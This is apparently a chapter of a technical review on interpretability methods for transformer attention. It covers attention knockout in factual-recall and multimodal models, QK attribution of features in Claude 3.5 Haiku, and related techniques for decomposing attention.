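The attention weights are the same in every row. In the second row, half of the head's support comes from the first position, but blocking attention to it changes nothing because the other positions supply the same thing. In the third row, the first position is an attention sink that contributes nothing, and blocking it doubles the head's support for the answer.

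*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, treats rescaling the remaining attention weights as an advantage, because a blocked head then reads from different positions while its output stays at the original scale. This is reasonable when the value vectors have similar lengths, but not when the blocked position is an attention sink with a short value vector.

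Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, used the same algebra to estimate the effect of a knockout without running one. They multiply each blocked weight by how far that position's support for the output exceeds the head's average, add up the results, and divide by one minus the total weight removed. They used this estimate to choose the heads that matter most for each word in an image caption. When they ran knockouts on six vision-language models, blocking these heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

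### When GPT-2 and GPT-J read the subject

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) completed correctly. The windows covered 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, slightly less than a fifth of each model's layers.

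Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seemed to receive information from the relation first and from the subject later. The order was the same when the relation came first in the prompt, although blocking attention to the relation then had a larger effect, spread over more layers.

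Most of the subject information came from the subject's last token, such as "nea" in "Pietro Mennea". GPT-2 usually kept its answer if the prompt's last position could still attend to that token. If it could attend only to an earlier token of the subject, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. In a left-to-right model, the last token of the subject is the only one of its tokens that can attend to the whole name.

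The 60 percent figure probably overstates the subject's role, because many of the prompts begin with the subject, and Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first position lowered the probability substantially whatever token was there. When they left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent, and in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5 percent.

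They called this a positional bias. A likely cause is the attention sink that many heads have on the first token. The 40 percent figure may be slightly too low, because a one-token subject at the start of a prompt would have remained readable.

### Three steps of recall

Knockout shows when the last position needs to read the subject, but not what it gets. Geva and colleagues combined it with other experiments to reach a three-step account of how the models recall a fact:

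1. Early layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. In later layers, the last position attends to the subject, and attention heads extract the one attribute that the relation asks for.

Knockout is the main evidence for only the second step. For the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a score for every word in the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position cut this share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 percent.

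For the third step, they converted each attention layer's output at the last position into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts, but for only 30.2 percent when they blocked attention to the subject. For MLP layers, without blocking, the figure was 31.3 percent. Replacing the subject's vectors with their versions from earlier layers reduced how often attention extracted the answer by up to half, so the third step depends on the first.

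The account also shows why an arrow from "Beats Music" to "by" is an incomplete description. At extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector favoured, so the heads were not simply passing on a finished answer. In 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, some head's OV circuit mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. One head in GPT-2, for example, maps "iPod" to "Apple". Part of the fact can therefore be stored in the head itself, and knockout can't distinguish this from storage at the subject's position.

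Geva and colleagues acknowledged that these conversions to words are approximate, especially in early layers. Their outline has still become standard. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "canonical", with the refinement that several mechanisms add up to produce the answer.

### Recall in other models and languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockouts on three multilingual models with 3.7 to 9 billion parameters. The last position again depended on the subject most heavily in later layers, and the curves were similar across languages. However, the effect of the other words was no longer confined to earlier layers. In XGLM, blocking them had the largest effect in early layers but still had some effect in the final ones. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked in early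 layers and again in later ones. Fierro and colleagues concluded that knockout alone could not determine the relation's path.

The final step, extracting the answer, also differed. In XGLM and EuroLLM, both MLPs and attention layers extracted it, and the MLPs often did so when no earlier attention layer had. The exception was English, where attention layers still did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2.

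Part of the difficulty is that "all the other words" only roughly picks out the relation. In "The official religion in Thailand is", the word "religion" specifies what to look up, while "the" and "in" add very little. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) marked the relation words by hand in a dataset covering six languages and blocked attention in six layers at a time. Both the subject and the relation mattered in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts alike.

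They also found evidence for the second step without blocking anything. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the vector at the last position most strongly favoured a word for the relation, such as "religion", in 43.3 percent of English prompts and 32.7 percent of prompts in other languages. The model also recalled fewer facts in the other languages.

The enrichment step may vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) set the outputs of whole attention layers or MLPs to zero at the subject's last token in 17 models. GPT models relied mainly on early MLPs, as Geva and colleagues had found, but models based on Qwen relied more on early attention layers. The evidence is mixed, because a gentler intervention on the same Qwen attention layers had little effect, which Choe and colleagues attributed to a weakness of the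 gentler method.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

All the early experiments used prompts that the model completed correctly, on the assumption that a correct answer meant the model had recalled a fact. But a model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact, for example by predicting Japanese citizenship from a Japanese name or by giving the most common answer to that kind of question.

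Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, estimated that 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 might rest on such shortcuts. Only about 478 were likely to be exact recall. They then built separate sets of prompts for four kinds of prediction:

- **Exact recall:** the model gives the correct answer consistently across several wordings, the subject is well known, and no shortcut is apparent.
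- **Heuristics:** the model answers consistently about an invented subject, so it can't have learned the fact.
- **Guesswork:** the model gives a suitable kind of answer, but only for one wording of the question.
- **Ordinary text:** the prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence that doesn't ask for a fact.

The table shows the largest falls in probability when they repeated the knockouts on GPT-2.

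| Kind of prediction | Example | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Palermo is the capital of" (Sicily) | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" (Ohio) | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" (Japan) | None | 20% |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" (the) | 7% | 50% |

The late reading of the subject is therefore more pronounced in exact recall than the original average suggested. The early reading of the relation is less pronounced, although the top of the range matches the original figure. Saynova and colleagues suggested that the CounterFact curves were roughly an average of exact recall and guesswork, and so described neither accurately.

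When the model gave a stock answer that fitted the wording of the question, blocking attention to the subject raised that answer's probability. This makes sense if the subject was the only part of the question that favored a different answer.

Saynova and colleagues used prompts that begin with the subject, so blocking the subject also blocked the likely sink at the first position. Yet the probability hardly changed for heuristics and ordinary text. Blocking the first position evidently doesn't ruin every prediction, which makes it more plausible that much of the 80 percent fall for exact recall comes from missing information. However, the four sets are not perfectly clean, since the filters for shortcuts miss some cases, and the causal tracing results changed with the model's confidence.

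### Indirect routes and the choice of window

Blocking a single layer often has little effect because the last position can read the same information one layer earlier or later. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, they saw no significant change, but blocking nine layers had a clear effect. Larger windows generally caused larger falls. The height of a knockout curve therefore depends partly on the chosen window size, and its position along the network is more informative, though wide windows make that position less precise.

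Many studies use windows for this reason, including *VLA-Trace* (2026), which examines models that control robots. It compares windowed knockouts with knockouts across all layers, which test whether a route is necessary at all.

Information can also reach a position indirectly. In "Beats Music is owned by", an early head may copy information about the subject to the position of "owned", and a later head may then copy it to "by". Blocking attention from "by" to "Beats Music" leaves this route open. *How Do VLMs Fail?* leaves such routes open because closing them all would require intervening at every layer, which would no longer show which layer matters. Its curves therefore measure direct reading at each depth, not the total flow of information.

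Saynova and colleagues found that when GPT-2 inferred citizenship from an invented name, blocking attention to the name lowered the probability of the answer only slightly, although the name was the only clue. Information from the name may have reached the words after it in layers before the blocked ones. Nobody has tested this explanation on those prompts.

Because information can take indirect routes, a damaged answer is also hard to interpret. If blocking attention to "owned" damages the answer, the answer may have depended on the relation or on information about the subject that had moved to that position. The same problem arose with BERT's upper layers.

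### Damage from the intervention itself

Models are not trained with blocked attention, so a fall in probability may come from the unfamiliar internal state rather than the missing information. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to a model without attention weights, calls the effect "not ecological" for this reason. It argues that damage confined to particular layers and positions is more likely to reflect specific missing information.

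Control knockouts are a more direct check. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how a model chooses between named options with written descriptions. It blocks attention from each option's marker to that option's description, four layers at a time, to test whether the choice depends on that connection. As controls, it also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. If the controls do as much damage, the effect isn't specific to reading the description.

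Another approach keeps the heads closer to their usual behaviour. In its ablations, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) restricts attention modules to the first token and the current one. Since many heads already use the first token as a sink, this should disturb the model less than forcing them to read other words. However, it can't isolate the effect of a single source token, because it blocks all the other tokens at once.

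### From images to answers

Researchers have also used knockout on models that combine text with images or sound. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of vectors and places them before the question, so researchers can use knockout to test how visual information reaches the answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied it to four LLaVA models and six types of question in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They concluded that lower layers pass general information about the image to the question's words, middle layers add details of the relevant objects, and higher layers pass the combined information to the last position.

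*What's in the Image?* (2024) also found that middle layers were critical, by blocking attention to the image at every layer after a chosen starting point. The model described images much more accurately when blocking started beyond the middle layers than when it started earlier.

*The Narrow Gate* (2024) used knockout to test several positions in the image part of the input that text tokens attended to strongly, and found that Chameleon-7B depended on them to very different degrees. Preventing text from attending to a single marker at the end of the image cut the score on a visual question benchmark from 0.51 to 0.25. Blocking the last image token cut it to 0.42, and blocking the 32nd token left it at 0.51.

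*Direct or Mediated?* (2026) also uses knockout, to trace sound information through audio-language models. It mainly uses examples that the models solve reliably, because knockout is hard to interpret when the model's original answer was uncertain. *Back to the Question* (2026) tests whether knockout can correct wrong answers. It takes questions that a model gets wrong when irrelevant images are present, blocks attention to those images, and counts how many answers become correct. An improvement suggests that the blocked route was carrying distracting information, although the rescaled attention to other positions could also help.

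### When another route takes over

Knockout studies of vision-language models had reached conflicting conclusions. Some found that the last position reads information about objects directly from the image, while Zhang and colleagues found that it gets this information through the question's words. To find out why the results differed, Salazar, Frank and colleagues compared knockout with activation patching on the same tasks in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

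In the patching test, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image but replaced the vectors at the text positions with those from a run on another image. The image and text positions then supported different answers, so the model's answer showed which positions it relied on. In the knockout test, they blocked one route at all layers and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for photographs.

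| Task | Answer followed in patching | Last position can't read image (change in points) | Question can't read image (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Image positions, 96.7% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | Text positions, 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location of an object | Text positions, 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Patching showed that the model relied on the image positions to name objects, but blocking the direct route to them did not hurt performance. Salazar and colleagues concluded that when this route is blocked, the model instead uses information that has already reached the text. To check that this information was enough, they replaced the image with random noise and supplied only the text vectors from the original run. The model still named the object correctly 81.9 percent of the time.

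This is similar to self-repair in GPT-2, but here accuracy recovered almost completely. Salazar and colleagues distinguish knockout, which tests whether a model needs a route, from patching, which tests whether it normally uses that route. A route may therefore carry information even if knocking it out has little effect, and the model may normally use several routes even if knocking one out has a large effect.

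The evidence for complete recovery has limits. Salazar and colleagues measured accuracy, which changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely one, so they may have missed a drop in the correct answer's probability. They also left some special tokens open, through which visual information could have passed, and the knockout test for naming objects used only 146 photographs. But the contrast between the two methods is large, and it also appeared on 400 simple synthetic images, where blocking the direct route changed nothing.

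The usual route can also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the permitted answers in the question, the model relied much more on the text positions to name an object, even though the task was the same. So a route found with one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

Blocking several routes together can reveal such redundancy. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that works through a problem in a series of internal vectors, called latent steps, instead of written words. Blocking the answer position from all six latent steps and the markers around them cut accuracy to 3.8 percent. Restoring the first latent step alone brought accuracy back to 87 percent, the second alone to 97 percent, and the third alone to 94 percent. Each of these steps was nearly enough by itself, so blocking only one would probably have made it look unimportant.

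Factual recall seems to have similar redundancy. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest sequence of layers that must process a subject before the model can recall a fact about it. The same fact often had several such sequences in different parts of the network, and none needed most of the layers. The peaks in a knockout curve therefore show where blocking does the most damage on average, but the model may still recall a particular fact in other ways.

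## Explaining why a head attends: feature-level studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Patching and knockout can show that an answer depends on attention between two positions, but not why a head attended to one position instead of another. For induction heads in a small model, researchers could work out the reason from the weights, because the query and the key encode the same token. In a large model, the match between query and key may depend on a rhyme, a grammatical role or the correctness of an answer, and an attention plot does not show which. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic have studied these matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, by breaking queries and keys into features.

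### Attribution graphs hold attention fixed

Anthropic's first method deliberately did not address why a head attends where it does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained sparse dictionaries to imitate a model's MLPs, using up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent whatever the dictionaries failed to reproduce. Each link shows how much one node adds to another.

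To make the amounts add up, they held every attention pattern fixed at its values from the original run, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their thought experiment. Each head then becomes a linear operation, so doubling a feature at one position doubles what the head delivers to another. The graph includes what the heads carry, which depends on the OV circuit, but omits the QK circuit, so it doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do.

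The omission sometimes matters little. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph traced the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph could not show.

For many other prompts, they found the graphs "essentially useless". One prompt mentioned visiting Aunt Sally and ended with a second "Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". The graph linked the first "Sally" directly to the answer, so it showed only that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but didn't show how the model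 had chosen that option.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this with a method they call QK attribution. It explains a head's score for a pair of positions, before softmax turns the scores into weights. Leaving out the division by the square root of the key's length, the score is

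s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x_i if x_j stays fixed, and linear in x_j if x_i stays fixed. Now use a sparse dictionary to write each residual stream vector as a sum of features:

x_i = Σ_a p_a u_a and x_j = Σ_b r_b u_b

Here u_a is the direction of feature a, p_a is its strength at the attending position, and r_b is the strength of feature b at the attended position. Multiplying out the two sums gives

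s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b p_a r_b (W_Q u_a · W_K u_b)

The full formula also has terms for biases and for the part of each vector that the dictionary does not capture. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. The number in brackets depends only on the head's weights, and its sign determines whether the pair raises or lowers the score.

Kamath and colleagues found a good example in a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table below uses invented numbers for two features at the second "Mary" and two at "Sue". Each feature's strength is in brackets, and each cell is the product of the two strengths and the head's number for that pair of features.

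| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The score is 3.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.6 = 4.5. About two thirds of it comes from ordinary induction, and most of the rest comes from both positions containing the name of an aunt or uncle. In the real heads, two pairs also contributed strongly and the other two did not. These heads also generally tended to attend to names. A single line on an attention plot can therefore have several independent causes.

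If 100 features are active at each position, one attention score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

### Which head carried the information

To apply QK attribution, researchers first have to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues find them by calculating how much each head contributes to a link between two features in an attribution graph, which they call the head loading:

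loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) A_h

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A_h is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The term in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. A head with a large attention weight can therefore have a small loading.

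The formula works only when a link crosses a single attention layer. Information can travel between features many layers apart through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and linking features only between neighbouring layers. But their graphs lack the linear links through MLPs that the earlier graphs had, so each graph may describe only the prompt it came from.

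### Aunt Sally and the second "Aunt"

For the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the final position. QK attribution suggested that these heads combined two rules, one favouring any name and the other favouring the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from their keys. They left the values alone, so "Sally" was still available to copy. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features helped the heads find the right position, because the intervention changed only the keys, which help determine where the heads attend.

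The features at "Sally" in turn depend on the first "Aunt". The heads that moved this information matched "first name" features at "Sally" with "title before a name" features at "Aunt", which also respond to words such as "Mr". On a plot, these heads would look as if they simply attend to the previous token. But content explains much of the score for this prompt, although Kamath and colleagues did not measure how much the distance between the tokens mattered.

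A French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) gave a similar result. The model normally answers "grand" (big). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made the model predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

### Choosing and checking an answer

In the multiple-choice question, a few heads carried the letter B to the final position. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. Part of this contribution came from a constant term in the query, so the heads tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any text. They did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

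Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B. In two further tests, they also added the features to option A or option C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of how it found the option it had marked as correct. But they could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

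When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether bananas are yellow, heads at the colour word attended back to "banana". Kamath and colleagues found one group, which they call concordance heads, that attended when the colour was right, and another, the discordance heads, that attended when the question said "red" instead. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this.

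Both groups of heads carried mostly generic information about nouns from "banana", which did not clearly explain why the model should answer "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The two cases differed in which heads attended. A plot of a discordance head would show a strong line between "red" and "banana". That line indicates a mismatch between the two, though a reader might take it as a sign that the model associates them.

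Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads lowered attention to "banana" in the concordance heads, raised it in the discordance heads, and changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "no" to "yes" took stronger interventions, perhaps because several things have to be right for a statement to be true but one mismatch is enough to make it false.

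The same heads seemed to check sums. In "18+5=23", the concordance heads matched features at "23" that represent numbers five apart with the "5". When the prompt had 6 instead of 5, the discordance heads attended more. Again, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

### What a single score leaves out

QK attribution explains one position's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In the "Mary Sue" example, if only one other position were available and it scored 1.5, "Sue" would get 95 percent of the attention. If that position scored 4.5, "Sue" would get only 50 percent, although its own feature pairs would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs at every position but have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from the alternatives.

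This matters for heads that attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. A head can do this by giving the first kind a higher score. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, for example, falls back on the start-of-text marker, and someone who examined only its attention to the marker would miss the priority rule.

Kamath and colleagues also left the role of position for later work. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the same pair of features can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, the heads should probably attend to the most recent one.

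Self-repair also makes the steering tests harder to interpret. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to steer so many heads because other heads started attending to "Sally" when the steered ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. A successful test on 10 percent of the heads therefore doesn't show that all of those heads normally supply the answer.

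Finally, the feature names are human interpretations based on texts in which each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues warned that such interpretations are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active.

### The same heads on ordinary text

The name researchers give a head also depends on which texts they examine. Kamath and colleagues labelled heads by their role in a single prompt and did not expect them to play only that role. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for examining a head across a large sample of ordinary text. The tool shows the head's strongest attention weights, finds the feature pairs behind any chosen link, and lets users try their own sentences. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

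One of these was an induction head that matches sounds. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, which made another line break more likely. This head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its matching rule. The usual induction score misses this behaviour because it counts only repeated tokens.

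Another head had at least three functions. Earlier research had described it as helping to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions, and together these functions covered most of the examples the researchers examined.

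Even the simplest of these functions had an unexplained limit. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this by testing every year in a fixed sentence, since neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested it.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers gave a different result. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped label the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant to what came next. The active features differed each time and pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together.

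Luger and colleagues suspect that this head has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the function precisely enough to test it. "Answer selection" accurately described the head's behaviour on one prompt but doesn't describe the head well in general.

### Attending to the one that doesn't belong

The hardest head to explain linked places and people for no obvious reason. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attended to things that did not belong with the current token.

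The researchers tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city.

The head's weights explain how this happens. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average over countries from each country's query and the average over cities from each city's key. They then compared the directions of the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

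| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | 0.17 |
| Country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of foreign cities | 0.01 |

In the residual stream, a country is slightly similar to its own cities. The head's query and key matrices reverse this similarity, so a country's own cities get low scores. The foreign city's score is close to neutral, but the city receives the most attention because softmax depends on relative scores and the others are lower. Explaining the foreign city's score alone would therefore reveal little about why the head attends to it.

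On ordinary text, the rule explained only some of the head's behaviour. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and in others all the places came from the same region. Luger and colleagues concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### A Zambia feature at the word "a"

In one of the confusing examples, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave 0.87 of its attention to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two words alone don't explain the link.

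In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The name of a Zambian charity, "chikumbuso", appeared earlier in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head in an earlier layer that attended from "a" to that word and whose OV circuit wrote Zambia features at "a". The later head was responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, although neither "Ivory" nor "a" refers to Zambia.

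Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names.

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka fit the rule. But the median for other countries is also far below 0.87, so being foreign explains only part of the original weight. The experiment changed the attending word and left the Zambia feature in place, so it gives only indirect evidence about the feature's role. Removing the feature from "a" would be a stronger test.

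The example shows that word labels can mislead badly. As in BERT's upper layers, the position held content from another token, and here that content seems to have helped determine where a head attended. Someone reading the plot would probably dismiss the line from "Ivory" to "a" as noise. To interpret it, they would need to know which features were active at both positions and which earlier head had put them there, and the plot doesn't show this.

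### One behaviour across many heads

QK attribution examines one head at a time, which may be the wrong unit if a behaviour is spread over several heads, a possibility researchers call attention superposition. In the simplest case, each head contributes a small part of the behaviour, which is recognisable only when someone looks at the heads together. The line-width head is the reverse case, in which one head has several functions.

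In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. Each of the replacement's 100,000 features moved between positions using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

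They also found signs of sharing across layers. A single dictionary for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. They considered this significant evidence but asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

These results show that mixtures of heads describe attention more compactly, but not that each mixture functions as a unit in the model. Luger and colleagues later wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in a few heads together. Anthropic may not prioritise this, because its interpretability team has shifted from fully explaining models' mechanisms towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months,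 as Lindsey (2026) announced in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### Contrastive covariance

Other groups have developed different ways to explain attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid dictionaries altogether. Their method still works on one head at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of behaviours spread over many heads, but it can find the part of a head's matching rule that depends on a chosen property:

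1. Choose a property that might explain the attention, such as belonging to the category that a question asks about.
2. Collect many pairs of queries and keys in which the property matches. Multiply each query by its key to get a table with an entry for every combination of their numbers, and average the tables to get C⁺.
3. Do the same for pairs in which the property doesn't match, keeping everything else as similar as possible, to get C⁻.
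4. Subtract the tables: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. What the two sets have in common cancels.
5. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into simple patterns, to find the directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of the five categories they tested, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. When they swapped these components between the keys of two items, much of the attention moved from one item to the other, but not all of it, so the heads also use something else.

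A second task described nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Some heads combined two rules, one based on the object's place in the list, which needed two or three directions, and one based on the object's identity, which needed nine or ten. Swapping both sets of directions moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping only one set moved less.

The method requires no training and shows how much of each score remains unexplained. But researchers have to guess which property a head responds to, such as a mismatch between countries, before the method can confirm it. In small artificial tests, the method also miscounted the directions when a head had too few dimensions to represent two properties separately.

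### Breaking up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues more directly address behaviours that span several heads, by splitting the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into pieces. Each piece of a weight matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction. They trained the pieces so that, on any input, the model needs only a few of them and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing its output much. To enforce this, they searched during training for the combinations of removals that changed the output most.

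A piece of a query matrix can affect every head in its layer. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. The algebra is the same as in QK attribution, but the pieces are parts of the model's own weights, and the analysis accounts for the distance between tokens.

The clearest result concerns attention to the previous token. Several heads in layer 1 attended there, including one that put about 60 percent of its attention on that token and that a researcher would normally call the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

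Other behaviours were concentrated in fewer heads. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" matched a key piece for "it", mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The match was crude, since a verb sometimes attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

This is good evidence that heads can share a mechanism. It may not be the example that Luger and colleagues asked for, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues also use the term superposition only for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them, and they had not shown that here.

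The decomposition loses a substantial amount of accuracy. Keeping only the pieces that the method judged important for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training computation. A more determined search for harmful removals could still ruin the output, so some of the pieces judged unimportant matter in combination.

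### Training the model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model to make it easier to explain. They add a gate to every attention weight and continue training:

new weight = G_ij A_ij

where A_ij is the ordinary weight after softmax. G_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise, where q_i and k_j are the query and key, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit.

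The gate acts after softmax, so closing it doesn't increase the other attention weights, whereas attention knockout does. A head can also read nothing by closing all its gates, so it doesn't need an attention sink.

| Model | Links left open | Loss before | Target loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

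Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. At the target values, perplexity is about 2 percent higher for GPT-2 and 4 percent higher for OLMo. In GPT-2, the average head kept far fewer than one link open per position, so a head usually read nothing.

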